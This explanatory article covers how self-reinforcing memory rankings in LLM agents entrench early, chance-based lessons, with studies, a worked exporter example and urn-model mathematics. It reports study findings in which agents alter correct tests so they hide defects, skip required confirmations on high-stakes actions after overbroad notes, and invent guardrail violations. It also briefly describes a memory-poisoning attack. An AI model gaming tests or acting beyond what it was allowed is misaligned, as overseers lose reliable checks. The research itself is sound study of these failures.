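# How self-reinforcing memory can entrench early mistakes in self-improving agents

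## How agents store lessons and rank them by confirmation

A language-model agent is a large language model that uses tools, such as a search engine, a database or a command line, to carry out tasks in several steps. Some agents get better at their tasks while the model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay fixed. Only the agent's memory store changes, which is the collection of texts that the agent keeps between tasks and can reread.

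Some of these texts are plain facts, such as a user's time zone. Others are lessons, general statements such as "Check the date format before uploading" that the agent infers from its past runs and stores to guide later tasks. After a few months, a store can hold more lessons than a model can usefully read at once, so the designer needs a rule for which to keep and which to show. An obvious rule is to favour lessons that the agent has used often, that were available when a task went well, or that keep appearing in its notes.

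Ranking lessons by confirmation makes the memory self-reinforcing, because the agent uses high-scoring lessons more often, which gives them more chances to score. For a true lesson, this does no harm and probably saves effort. But a false lesson can gain points the same way, and one stored early has few rivals. Entrenchment means that a lesson keeps guiding the agent longer than the evidence for it warrants. Lock-in is the limiting case, in which there is a positive probability that the agent never abandons the worse lesson. How the memory behaves depends heavily on the details of scoring, especially which events add a point to a lesson's score.

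### The memory loop

Suppose that every morning, a company's operations agent must export the previous day's orders to a file for the accounting department. The company is invented, but real systems run the same loop. The agent has a main exporter that succeeds 80% of the time and a backup exporter that succeeds 60% of the time. Its instructions don't include these rates, and it observes only whether each day's export worked.

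When a task arrives, the system begins with retrieval, which means choosing which stored items to show the model. Software typically compares the wording of the task with the wording of the stored items, sorts the items by score, or does some of both. The model then reads the task and the retrieved lessons together and acts. It calls an exporter, reads the error message if there is one, and perhaps tries the other tool. The outcome is either a file or no file. The record of the run, including the task, the agent's actions, its observations and the outcome, is called a trajectory. A model, often the same one, then reads the trajectory and may write a new lesson or revise an old one. Finally, the system updates the scores of the lessons involved, so the store is slightly different when the next task arrives.

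A lesson's updated score affects whether the agent reads it at the next retrieval. What the agent reads affects what it does, and what it does changes the score again. The agent therefore gets a biased sample of evidence, mostly about lessons that already rank high.

One Monday the main exporter fails. The agent tries the backup, which works, and stores the lesson "use the backup first". Every line of Monday's trajectory is accurate, but an agent that follows this lesson will start each morning with a tool that fails on 40 days in a hundred instead of 20. The lesson came from chance, which makes it a spurious lesson. Spurious lessons come from chance, a misreading or a passing circumstance, and do not hold for later tasks.

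### Four events that count as confirmation

A confirmation is any event that raises a lesson's score. Reinforcement is how much one confirmation raises the score, and a higher score makes the agent more likely to use the lesson again. Designers have chosen quite different events as confirmations, and these events are evidence of quite different things.

Use is the easiest event to record. Some systems count a use whenever a search returns the lesson, while stricter ones count it only when the agent cites the lesson. Either way, a use is evidence that the lesson is relevant to incoming tasks. It also partly reflects the ranking, since a lesson near the top has more chances to be used. But it is not evidence that the lesson is true. Our agent will follow "use the backup first" and log a use whether or not the backup works that morning.

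Presence at a success is a better sign, though only by comparison with something. The system notes that a lesson was in front of the model during a run and that the run succeeded. The backup lesson will collect such a success on about 60% of the mornings when the agent follows it. That looks like a respectable record until one sets it beside the 80% that the agent would have had by starting with the main exporter. The lesson may also have had nothing to do with the result, as when a note about date formats sits in the context while the export succeeds for other reasons. (A proposed score called Memory Worth rests on two counters of this kind, one for successes and one for failures.)

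A lesson can also rise in rank when the same claim appears again in the next day's notes, a weekly summary or an edited version of the original. The repeated claim adds a second observation if a separate run led the agent to the same conclusion without the first note in view. If the agent wrote the second note after reading the first, both rest on the same observation.

A favourable grade, meaning a verdict that the run succeeded or that the lesson is right, can also count as confirmation. It is only as reliable as the grader. Accounting software that opens the exported file and finds every order in it is a more reliable check than a user's thumbs-up. A self-grade, in which the agent or a related model judges whether a run succeeded, may repeat the misreading that produced the lesson.

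### Scores that a judgment moves

The oldest of the four ranking rules considered here comes from *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023). It is now mainly of historical interest, but it set a pattern for later rules. The *ExpeL* agent practises on training tasks, retries the ones it fails, and keeps its trajectories. A model (GPT-4 in the experiments) then reads the trajectories in batches, each containing either a failed and a successful attempt at the same task or a set of successes from different tasks. After each batch, the model edits a running list of lessons, which the paper calls insights.

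The model can add an insight, upvote it, edit its wording or downvote it. A new insight starts with an importance count of 2. Each upvote or edit raises the count by 1, and each downvote lowers it by 1. An insight leaves the list when its count reaches zero, so two downvotes remove a new insight unless an upvote or edit has raised its count first. Zhao and colleagues chose this design because even a successful trajectory can be a poor one and lead the model to draw spurious insights from it.

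The prompt has the model upvote a rule that is "strongly relevant for the task" and downvote one that contradicts or duplicates other rules. Relevance has more to do with usefulness than truth, and a duplicate can be correct. An edit also raises a rule's importance count, even when the model made it because the old wording was inadequate. The count therefore combines restatements and favourable grades with some tidying, such as downvotes for duplicates.

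Still, the ExpeL count can do little to reinforce itself, because it decides only whether an insight stays on the list. By test time the voting has ended, and the agent receives the full list regardless of the counts, along with past successes on similar tasks. ExpeL also outperformed ReAct, a comparable agent without stored experience. It completed 59% of tasks against ReAct's 40% on ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, and scored 39% against 28% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require looking things up in Wikipedia. These gains are the reason to store lessons, so any remedy for entrenchment has to preserve most of the improvement.

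Two years later, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the single importance count with a pair of counts in *Agentic Context Engineering*. Their framework, ACE, has three roles. A Generator attempts the tasks, a Reflector draws lessons from the trajectories, and a Curator turns the lessons into short entries in a "playbook". In their main experiments, one model filled all three roles. Each entry has an identifier and two counters, which record how often it was marked helpful and how often harmful. OpenJarvis' *ace_optimizer*, which documents a wrapper for the same software, gives a sample entry that advises the agent to keep the exact fraction in a unit conversion until it rounds. The entry has five helpful marks and no harmful ones.

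If the backup fails one morning, our exporter agent's Reflector can mark "use the backup first" as harmful, and the lesson's harmful counter records the mark. Zhang and colleagues write that a clean-up step, which merges near-duplicates, can also filter out entries with a harmful record. But *ACE*, a note from the Commonplace project, reviewed the public code as it stood in early 2026 and found that the Curator's only working operation was to add entries. The Reflector's marks did update the counters, but the code had no robust way to revise or retire bad advice. On that reading, an entry with ten harmful marks stays in the playbook with its record beside it, and the model itself has to discount it.

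Whether the marks are right depends on the feedback. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated phone and web apps, ACE raised the average score from 42.4% to 57.2% without access to correct answers. The Reflector got enough feedback from seeing whether the agent's code ran or crashed. Labelling terms in financial documents offers no such signal, and accuracy on that task fell from 70.7% to 67.3% when the playbook grew during the test without correct answers to learn from. Zhang and colleagues explain that without reliable feedback, "spurious or misleading signals" can pollute the context.

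They also tested how much bad advice a playbook can tolerate. When they instructed the Reflector to write harmful advice at every step, accuracy on the financial task dropped to 66.7%, below the 70.7% of the model without a playbook. With harmful advice at every fifth step, accuracy was 76.1%, close to the 78.3% reached with a clean playbook. This suggests that playbooks can tolerate scattered errors. The experiment is less relevant to entrenchment, because they spread the bad advice evenly over the run and measured the final accuracy. They did not plant one false entry at the start and track its counters.

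### Scores that use moves

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, ranks its memories by how many times each has been used. Its memory feature is off by default. According to OpenAI's user guide, *Memories*, the feature turns earlier conversations into local files that hold preferences, recurring workflows, project conventions and "known pitfalls", the category closest to a lesson. Codex writes these files in the background after a conversation has been idle for some time. OpenAI advises users to keep rules that must always apply in separate, checked-in documents.

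OpenAI's *Memories* (2026), the developers' description in the code repository from late April, sets out two phases. In the extraction phase, a model reads each past session and writes a detailed memory of it and a short summary. In the consolidation phase, the software selects a limited number of these session memories, and an internal agent works them into the files that later sessions use. To make the selection, the software ignores any memory last used too long ago. If a memory has never been used, the software checks its date instead, so that new memories are not excluded. It then sorts the rest by usage count, highest first, and breaks ties by most recent use.

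OpenAI's developers introduced this ordering on 26 February 2026, according to the project's *Commit graph* (2026). Before that, the most recent memories came first. The code change, *feat: use memory usage for selection*, includes tests of the rule. In one test, two memories have been used five times each and a third has been used once, an hour ago. The software ranks the two with five uses first, although one of them was last used ten days ago. In another test, the software drops a memory with nine uses that has sat idle for 31 days, because the default limit is 30, but keeps a two-day-old memory that no session has ever used.

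According to *Memory Lifecycle Management* (Vaughan, 2026), Codex's agent is instructed to cite the memory files and lines it draws on, and each citation adds one to a memory's use count. A citation shows that the agent relied on a memory, but not that the task then went well, and the query that selects memories has no term for success or failure. *Codex CLI Memory Internals* (Vaughan, 2026) therefore overstates what the count measures when it describes a "natural feedback loop" in which memories that prove useful in practice survive longer.

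The expiry rule removes advice that nobody needs any more, but it doesn't remove a wrong lesson in daily use, because every citation resets the clock. The agent counts citations for the memory of a whole session rather than for each statement in it. If the session from that bad Monday also recorded the correct path to the accounting folder, the agent may cite its memory every day for the path, and each citation will count toward "use the backup first" as well.

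Codex's ranking excludes memories only when more are eligible than the limit allows. The February version admitted up to 1,024 session memories by default, so for a user with fewer eligible ones, only the age limit excluded any. Even then, usage counts can matter because, as Vaughan notes, the consolidating agent has access to them and can use them to decide which memories to preserve and which to display prominently.

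OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, has the most elaborate rule of the four. Its "dreaming" feature, which the user must switch on, runs at three every morning by default and decides which short-term notes become long-term memory. OpenClaw's *Dreaming*, in its version of July 2026, describes three phases with names borrowed from sleep. The light phase gathers recent notes and removes duplicates. The REM phase looks for recurring themes. The deep phase scores the candidates and appends those that pass to the long-term file. The base score is a weighted sum:

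score = 0.30 × relevance + 0.24 × frequency + 0.15 × query diversity + 0.15 × recency + 0.10 × consolidation + 0.06 × conceptual richness

Relevance is how well the note matched the searches that returned it, on average. Frequency is the number of short-term signals the note has gathered, and query diversity is the number of distinct queries or days in which it came up. Recency is the note's freshness, which halves every 14 days by default. Consolidation measures whether the note recurs over several days, and conceptual richness is the density of its concept tags.

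Frequency, query diversity and consolidation all measure repetition, and together they make up 0.49 of the total weight. An older OpenClaw page, from early April 2026, listed only four signals, with frequency and relevance at 0.35 each and diversity at 0.15. Frequency has since lost about a third of its weight, but the total for repetition has barely changed, from 0.50 to 0.49.

A note must also clear three thresholds. For the nightly run, OpenClaw's *Memory* lists a minimum score of 0.8, three recalls and three distinct queries, along with a maximum age of 30 days. The defaults for promoting a note by hand are slightly looser, at 0.75, three recalls and two queries. If each signal runs from 0 to 1, as the weights suggest, a note with perfect relevance, freshness and richness scores only 0.51. To pass the nightly run it needs another 0.29, nearly all of which must come from repetition.

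OpenClaw also gives a note a small boost, which fades with time, when the light or REM phase touches it. It describes this as a boost "for repeated dreaming revisits". These revisits can happen without any new task, user question, or successful or failed export in between. The boost therefore rewards restatement almost entirely, since the system raises a note's score for having gone over it again. How often this tips a note over the threshold would have to be measured, and it may be rare.

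OpenClaw's developers have blocked some obvious ways for mistakes to enter long-term memory. The feature also writes a narrative diary, but text from the diary cannot become long-term memory. The deep phase rereads the live file before promoting a note, so the user's deletions and corrections take effect. OpenClaw's later release notes, *v2026.8.1*, add that users can remove memories the software derived from their conversations.

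OpenClaw comes closest to testing a lesson with its "shadow trial". An agent answers a prompt without the candidate memory and again with it, and the answers are compared to judge whether the memory is helpful, neutral or harmful. A batch of these trials against real exports would be the right way to test "use the backup first". However, OpenClaw uses the trials only for reporting. A verdict can reorder the candidates or mark one as rejected for that pass, but it cannot promote a memory or write to the long-term file, and the production system does not run these trials.

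### One week of exports under two rules

The exporter agent shows the difference between counting uses and counting successes. Suppose the system shows the model only the top-ranked lesson about exports, and each lesson enters the store with credit for the run that produced it. One version of the system ranks lessons by number of uses, and the other by success share, the fraction of a lesson's uses that ended in a successful export. The example covers a typical week, in which the main exporter works on four days out of five and the backup on three.

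| Day | Ranking by uses: first tool tried | Uses (backup lesson / main lesson) | Ranking by success share: first tool tried | Success share (backup lesson / main lesson) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Main fails, backup works; agent stores "use the backup first" | 1 / – | Same | 1 of 1 / – |
| Tuesday | Backup works | 2 / – | Same | 2 of 2 / – |
| Wednesday | Backup fails, main works; agent stores "use the main exporter first" | 3 / 1 | Same | 2 of 3 / 1 of 1 |
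| Thursday | Backup fails | 4 / 1 | Main works | 2 of 3 / 2 of 2 |
| Friday | Backup works | 5 / 1 | Main works | 2 of 3 / 3 of 3 |

Up to Wednesday evening, both versions have been through the same events and hold the same two lessons. They diverge on Thursday morning. Ranking by uses puts the backup lesson ahead by 3 to 1, so the agent starts with the backup, which fails for the second day in a row. Both failures raised the lesson's score because the agent used the lesson on both days, and no export result could have lowered it. The backup lesson could lose first place only if the main lesson were used more often, and the main lesson isn't used at all while it is never shown to the model.

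When lessons are ranked by success share, Wednesday's failure lowers the backup lesson from 100% to 67%, and the new lesson overtakes it. The ranking changed after only one failure here, which was partly luck.

This works only if the score counts failures. If the rule added a point for each success and ignored failures, the backup lesson would have been ahead 2 to 1 on Wednesday and would have gained about six more points in every ten days of use. Subtracting a point for each failure helps, but a lesson that succeeds 60% of the time still gains 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points per use on average. The score of "use the backup first" therefore climbs over a month of steady use, even though each failure lowers it on the day.

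Ranking lessons by their share of successes makes a correction possible but does not guarantee it. If the main exporter had failed on Thursday, as it does one day in five, the main lesson would have dropped to one success in two uses, and the backup lesson, with two in three, would have ranked first again on Friday morning. Whether an early error keeps its lead depends on what the agent counts, how large each reinforcement is, where the evidence comes from and whether the losing lesson ever gets another trial.

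## How one chance outcome becomes a stored lesson

The exporter agent's lesson, "use the backup first", was false before the memory store ranked anything. A failure like Monday's is likely to happen early. If the main exporter succeeds 80% of the time, the chance of at least one failure is about 67% in the first five mornings (1 − 0.8⁵) and about 89% in the first ten.

Monday's run was real evidence, though, and an agent with no other evidence should lean toward the backup. Suppose it knows that one exporter succeeds 80% of the time and the other 60%, but not which is which. If the main exporter is the better one, the probability that it fails and the backup then works is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. If the backup is better, the probability is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Starting from even odds, the agent should now be 0.32 / (0.12 + 0.32), or 73%, confident that the backup is better. But the stored sentence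 is worded as an order and doesn't record that confidence, so on Tuesday the agent can't tell from the wording whether it is based on one morning or three hundred.

With a long record, the same failure means almost nothing. If a tool has succeeded in 202 of 240 runs, one more failure lowers its rate from 84.2% to 83.8%. An agent that rejects the tool despite having this record is judging a sound decision by its result, which psychologists call outcome bias. The idea comes from *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), in which participants were given descriptions of medical decisions and gambles, along with how they had turned out. Participants judged a decision to be better when it had ended well, even though they knew everything the decision maker had known. The first of these experiments had only 20 participants, but a preregistered replication with 692, *Outcomes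 Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), found the same effect.

### A test with assigned luck

Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, tested whether models write this bias into their lessons and act on it in the next run. The study uses 256 synthetic worlds, each with a recurring task, such as exporting data or sending invoices, two interchangeable tools for it, and a log of each tool's last 180 to 365 runs. The better tool succeeded in 80–93% of its logged runs and the worse one in 50–70%. Nakayashiki kept only worlds in which the better tool would still be clearly better after one more run, whatever its result.

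Each world has four versions of a scripted previous run. The agent chose either the better or the worse tool, and the tool either succeeded or returned a transient error, such as a notice that a server was temporarily unavailable. Nakayashiki assigned the outcomes, so they were not evidence of whether the agent had chosen well. A model read the run and wrote a lesson, following the instructions of ReasoningBank, a 2025 memory system with public code. Then a fresh session of the same model, the reader, received the task, the log, the previous result and one memory item, and named the tool it would call first in the next run. The memory item was either the lesson from that run, the lesson from the same run with the opposite outcome, an irrelevant fact, or a bare order to use the worse tool.

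Eleven models from eight companies wrote 33,789 lessons and gave 90,084 valid answers. Nakayashiki had published and timestamped the protocol, prompts and analysis code before the first model call, so the comparison could not be picked afterwards to make the results look better.

After the better tool failed by chance, readers given the lesson from that failure named the worse tool in 11.6% of next runs. Readers given the irrelevant fact and readers given the lesson from a successful run each did so in 0.4%. All readers saw the same log.

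The main estimate also subtracts whatever a reported failure does by itself. With the lesson in memory, the worse-tool rate was 11.6% after a failure and 0.1% after a success. With the irrelevant fact, the rates were 0.4% and 0.1%. The interaction is the difference between these two differences:

(11.6% − 0.1%) − (0.4% − 0.1%) = 11.2 percentage points

Nakayashiki reports it as +0.112, with a 95% interval from 0.097 to 0.126.

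How much of this is error depends on what the reader could reasonably believe about the failure. The interaction was +0.042 in the half of the worlds where the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events and that the next run had always started normally. It was +0.181 in the other half, where the log had only the counts. Without the statement, a reader might suspect that the tool was still down, and starting with the other one would be a reasonable precaution. The smaller figure is therefore the better estimate of plain error, although the two halves contain different worlds and the comparison is only descriptive.

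The lesson also had an effect only after a fresh failure. When readers saw the same failure-written lesson after a success of the better tool, they named the worse tool in only 0.2% of runs. This weakens a strong claim about entrenchment, because a lesson that works only right after a failure doesn't misdirect the agent the rest of the time. It also leaves open whether the readers were influenced by the advice or by reading about the failure twice. A memory item that reported the failure without drawing a lesson would help settle this. *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026), a study of agents that fix Python bugs, did include a bare notice that the last attempt had failed, but its data could not distinguish the effect of a lesson from that of the notice.

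Good luck had much less effect than bad luck. After a lucky success of the worse tool, the corresponding interaction was +0.002, with an interval from −0.001 to +0.005. The log contained evidence against the worse tool, and one success was apparently not enough to outweigh it. The scripted agent also explained its good choices but not its bad ones, which may have contributed. On our Monday both kinds of luck occurred together, and this result suggests that the main exporter's failure was the more dangerous of the two. But the exporter agent has no such log, so good luck may have more effect there.

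An agent can turn a success into a lesson even when the cause of the success is unclear. *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) describes a robot-controlling agent that had to put a pen in a holder. In four of its seven training successes, the official success signal came during a late adjustment, when the pen already seemed to be standing in the holder. The agent recorded in its memory that such a move "can precede success without proving its exact mechanism" but still recommended it. The agent then succeeded in only 5 of 20 test episodes, but this doesn't show that the lesson was wrong, because the task may simply be hard.

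Nakayashiki measured one step in a longer process. Each reader saw one stored lesson, once, and named a tool without running it. Nothing accumulated, no retrieval system chose among competing lessons, and no score changed. Having the full log favoured the reader, so an agent without one might do worse. An agent that kept running the task might do better, because it would also gather new evidence.

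### Eleven models, eleven results

The results vary widely around the average of 11.6%. The table shows how often each model named the worse tool in the next run after the better one failed by chance. The last two columns show the results for two rewritten versions of the lesson-writing instruction.

| Model | Lesson, original instruction | Irrelevant fact | Lesson, with note on judging the decision | Lesson, single neutral instruction |
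|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 4.3% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 0% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 0% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 0% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 0% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 0% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
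| Average of all eleven | 11.6% | 0.4% | 7.5% | 3.1% |

A lesson can name the worse tool to warn against it. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, attributed one failure to "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)" and advised staying with the more reliable tool. 67% of Opus's failure lessons named the worse tool, but readers of its lessons never chose that tool. None of Grok 4.7's failure lessons named the worse tool, yet readers of its lessons chose it in about one run in ten.

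The harmful lessons that Nakayashiki prints are mostly sensible when read alone. One by Qwen 3.8 Max advises that if a backup tool fails, the agent should immediately try the other tool in the same run. This is good advice for recovering from an error, but the model that read it took it as a reason to start the next run with the less reliable tool, in a world where, according to the log, failures were independent. The fault may lie in the lesson or in how the model applied it. Because every model read only its own lessons, the study can't separate the two.

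Kimi K3 followed the bare order to use the worse tool in none of 1,024 answers, and Grok 4.7 followed it in four. Lessons that gave reasons did influence both models, so a developer who tested a memory system only by planting bare orders would have passed both without finding this weakness.

### Instructions that presuppose a fault

ReasoningBank gives the model one instruction for writing memories from successful runs and another for failed ones. After a failure, the model must "first reflect and think why the trajectory failed" and then write down ways to prevent it, preferably "concrete, actionable recovery procedures". When a good tool fails by chance, the model should conclude that the agent did nothing wrong and should change nothing, which the instruction allows but does little to encourage.

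Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Guardrails*, isolated the effect of such wording in a case where nothing had failed. They showed five models records of a simple board game in which every move was legal. The models could switch on guardrails, which are software checks that block certain actions, and one of these was meant to prevent violations of an unnamed special rule, none of which occurred. But when some games happened to include a return to the same square, the models switched on that guardrail in 15 of 60 runs and cited a violation, apparently borrowing a rule against repetition from other board games. One model, glm-5.1, accounted for 11 of the 15.

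The original instruction told the models that they were looking at failing games. When Wang and colleagues replaced this with neutral wording, the invented violations fell to 0 of 60. Keeping the original wording but adding one sentence stating that the list of rules was complete also reduced them to 0 of 60.

Neutral wording was not enough once the process ran in a loop. When the models could only add guardrails, the phantom guardrail had entered 11 of 60 loops by the fourth round, even though the prompt was neutral and reported a perfect score. (ACE's public code, as reviewed in early 2026, could also only add entries.) When the model had to cite an episode in which a checker confirmed the failure, the phantom guardrail entered none of 60 loops, and the fixes for real failures were still admitted. That rule would not have stopped "use the backup first", because Monday's failure did happen.

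Nakayashiki tried two changes to the wording to address failures that are real but accidental. The first added three sentences to both ReasoningBank instructions. These told the model to judge whether the decision was sound given the information the agent had beforehand, stated that "a single outcome is not by itself evidence" for or against the decision, and allowed a different recommendation only if the decision had been unsound. This lowered the average worse-tool rate from 11.6% to 7.5%. The second change used the same neutral instruction after successes and failures, and gave the model the option of saying that nothing needed to change. The rate fell to 3.1%.

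The added note and the neutral instruction are both easy to implement, and a designer should probably adopt something like the neutral instruction. It combined neutral wording with permission to change nothing, so nobody can tell which of the two did more. Of the six models with the largest effects, the added note clearly helped three and the neutral instruction clearly helped five. Neither had much effect on Mistral Large 4.

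Telling the model that one outcome proves little may also have a drawback that the experiment could not detect, because it included only temporary failures. If the main exporter had broken permanently on Monday, a model that had just read this caution might have written nothing, and the agent would have kept calling a broken tool. The designer has to weigh that delay against the harm of a false warning, which can last because the agent stops trying the tool.

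A stricter approach makes the model decide whether there is a lesson before drafting one. The prompt in *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) has the model first answer STORE or NO_MEMORY. The model may store a rule only if the agent made an identifiable decision, an observed result connects that decision to progress or to an avoided error, and the rule stays useful without the details of the case. An unexplained failure alone counts as NO_MEMORY. For Monday's export, this should exclude "the main exporter is unreliable". It would still allow "if the main exporter fails, try the backup", since the backup did produce the file. That lesson is true, but Qwen's reader ignored the condition in a similar one.

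### From one case to a standing rule

Losing a condition can do as much harm as misjudging a cause. Suppose the main exporter's server is down for two of the next sixty mornings. "Start with the backup while the server is down" is a correct lesson, but if it is shortened to "Start with the backup", it is wrong on the other 58 mornings. Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) formalize this in *The Memory Trap*. If acting directly is right only in the original context c₀, and the agent follows its note exactly, then dropping the context raises the rate of harmful actions from zero to P(x ≠ c₀), the share of later situations x that fall outside c₀.

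In one experiment, a user told a coding agent to stop asking for confirmation during a minor chore, such as deleting an old to-do file, and the agent wrote a note about the instruction. Across five models, 69–94% of the notes stated a standing rule for future sessions. Of 599 notes, 93% were broader than the user's instruction, by an average of about two levels on a five-level scale. The notes then affected how agents acted in simulated tasks with much higher stakes, such as large payments. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted without the necessary check in 66–81% of episodes with a note, compared with less than 1% without memory.

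In another experiment, the agent correctly updated an outdated software test to match working code. It later faced the reverse situation, in which the test was right and the code had a defect. With a note from just one earlier test update in memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 altered the correct test in 52% of episodes so that it no longer caught the defect, compared with 11% without memory.

Most of the damage seems to come from writing the rule. After ten repairs, Claude Sonnet 5 hid the defect in 82% of episodes when it had its own notes and in under 1% when it had the raw transcript of the same work. Storing the transcript with the lesson may therefore help, but it isn't a complete safeguard. Raw transcripts also raised the rate of unsafe actions in the confirmation experiments, because the model can overgeneralize while reading as well as while writing. Designers can't rely on inspecting the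 notes either, since Liang and colleagues found that a note's breadth did not consistently predict how much harm it did.

### Correlations that more runs do not remove

Further runs would expose a chance error if the agent did them and counted the results properly, but other spurious lessons only look stronger as the evidence grows. An underspecified task can produce some of these, because the model has to guess the grading criteria. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) examines three causal patterns that make two things correlate in an agent's memory although neither causes the other.

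In explicit confounding, the memory records the common cause. Household agents that visit the fridge first often succeed because many of them have been asked to cool something. In the benchmark's data, the correlation between an early fridge visit and success was 0.62, but it fell to 0.03 after adjusting for task type. In unmeasured confounding, the memory has no record of the common cause. A well-tuned agent may both search rooms in a spiral and complete more tasks, which makes the spiral look effective. Collider bias comes from the choice of what to store. If a system keeps only runs that succeeded or contained something unusual, every ordinary run in the store is a success, so unusual steps will seem to cause failure.

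The study found and validated 21,972 such pairs in four existing datasets, which cover household tasks, science experiments, long conversations and online shopping. It planted them in memory records and posed questions that tempt the agent to rely on them, such as whether a task will succeed given that the agent went to the fridge first. With the model Qwen3.6-27B on household tasks, adding the memory system A-Mem raised ordinary accuracy from 51.9% to 76.3%. But it also raised reliance on the spurious pattern from 10.6% to 39.5% for explicit confounding, from 7.3% to 61.8% for unmeasured confounding, and from 15.8% to 33.2% for collider bias.

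Some of that increase follows from the design, because the misleading records were in the memory and a model without memory never saw them. The figures show how readily an agent accepts a misleading record once it retrieves one, but they are weak evidence of how often such records arise in normal use.

The proposed remedy, CAMEL, changes how the system stores and finds memories without touching the model or the text. Many memory systems represent each entry as a vector, a list of numbers that encodes its meaning, and retrieve the entries whose vectors best match the task. Entries from the same step of a run share a context, such as being in front of the fridge. CAMEL estimates that shared part as the average vector μ of the step's entries, and stores what is left of each entry's vector h:

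h̃ = h − μ

It also chooses which entries to store by how new their content is, regardless of whether the run succeeded. This is meant to prevent collider bias.

At retrieval, CAMEL looks for directions in which the stored vectors differ a lot between steps but little within a step, and treats them as context rather than content. It scores each retrieved entry by its median extent along these directions and ranks entries with low scores first. An entry that matched the task mainly because of its context therefore moves down the list. The calculation is simple arithmetic and adds a fraction of a millisecond per operation.

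With the Llama 4 model and A-Mem on household tasks, CAMEL reduced reliance on explicit confounding from 31.7% to 12.7%, on unmeasured confounding from 48.3% to 29.0%, and on collider bias from 24.9% to 6.5%. Ordinary accuracy rose from 58.4% to 66.0%, so here the agent kept the benefit of having a memory after the correction. Unmeasured confounding remained the hardest to remove, and on the shopping tasks CAMEL reduced reliance on it only from 67.2% to 47.9%.

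An attacker spread one misleading claim over many steps, wording it differently each time. No single step's average contained enough of the claim to subtract, so the retrieval test classified it as genuine content. The same weakness could affect ordinary lessons, because an honest agent that restates its own mistake after each run may produce a similar pattern.

CAMEL is also a poor fit for the lesson from Monday's export. That lesson came from one accident, so there is no repeated pattern of contexts for the method to detect. And because CAMEL reorders entries a search has already returned, if "use the backup first" is the only stored lesson about exports, it will still reach the model.

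## What urn models predict about an early lead

By Wednesday evening of the example week, "use the backup first" had three recorded uses and "use the main exporter first" had one. The system ranked lessons by uses and showed the model only the top one, so "use the backup first" would keep its lead. A less strict system would sometimes show the second lesson, for instance by picking a lesson at random with better odds for higher scores. Mathematicians have studied this kind of competition for about a century, usually by imagining an urn of coloured balls.

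In an urn model of an agent's memory, each colour of ball stands for a lesson, and the number of balls of that colour is the lesson's score. The agent chooses a lesson to use by drawing a ball at random, then puts the ball back. If the use counts as a confirmation, the agent adds another ball of that colour. The memory's designer has to decide how strongly the counts affect the draw and which uses add a ball.

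### One ball for every use

In the simplest version, each use of a lesson adds a ball for that lesson, and a lesson's chance of being used equals its share of the balls. This is the Pólya urn, which the mathematician George Pólya proposed as a model of spreading disease, among other things. Pemantle's *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (2007) is the standard guide to the urn and related models.

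Suppose the urn holds N balls and a fraction x of them belong to the backup lesson. With probability x the agent uses that lesson and its count rises from Nx to Nx + 1. Otherwise its count stays at Nx. Either way the total becomes N + 1, so the expected new share is

[x(Nx + 1) + (1 − x)Nx] / (N + 1) = (Nx + x) / (N + 1) = x

On average, then, the share doesn't change. The leader grows at the same proportional rate as everyone else, even though people often describe such processes as "the rich get richer".

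Within each history, the backup lesson's share settles down, but the value it settles at varies between histories. It settles because each new ball matters less as the urn fills. With 10 balls in the urn, one more can move the share by up to 9 percentage points, but with 1,000 balls, it moves the share by less than a tenth of a point. If both lessons start with one ball, the chance that the first two uses are both backup is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance of two main uses is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. More generally, after n draws, every number of backup uses from 0 to n is equally likely, so the long-run share is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. In one history out of ten, the backup lesson ends up with more than 90% of all uses, even though both lessons started with equal chances.

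The probability of a sequence of draws does not depend on their order. The sequence backup, backup, main has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and main, backup, backup has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12. By de Finetti's theorem, the draws therefore have the same statistics as tosses of a biased coin whose bias was picked at random beforehand. A year of logs would look like a steady preference for the backup lesson, which a better lesson might also produce, and an auditor could not tell from the use counts alone that the preference was an accident.

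If two lessons start with a and b balls, the first lesson's long-run share follows a Beta(a, b) distribution, with density proportional to xᵃ⁻¹(1 − x)ᵇ⁻¹. One early confirmation for the backup lesson makes this Beta(2, 1), whose density is 2x, so the probability that its long-run share exceeds one half is 1 − (1/2)² = 75%. At Wednesday's count of 3 to 1, the probability is 1 − (1/2)³ = 87.5%. A late confirmation has much less effect. If each lesson already has 100 balls, one more gives that lesson only a 53% chance of a long-run majority.

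Pemantle mentions that economists call this random outcome "lock-in". By the stricter definition used here, it is only entrenchment, because neither lesson ever drops out of use. An agent whose backup lesson settles at 80% will still start with the main exporter one morning in five. But it never benefits from doing so, because the counts don't record whether the exports worked.

### Favouring the leader by more than its share

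To model stricter or looser ranking, one can raise the counts to a power γ (gamma) before comparing them:

chance of using lesson 1 = n₁^γ / (n₁^γ + n₂^γ)

The Pólya urn has γ = 1. The table shows how other values of γ affect Wednesday's lead, and how likely a 2-to-1 lead is to become a long-run majority.

| γ | Chance that a lesson leading 3 to 1 is used next | Long-run result | Chance that a 2-to-1 lead becomes a lasting majority |
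|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63% | Shares even out | None; both shares approach one half |
| 1 | 75% | Shares settle at random values | 75% |
| 2 | 90% | One lesson gets all later uses | 88% |
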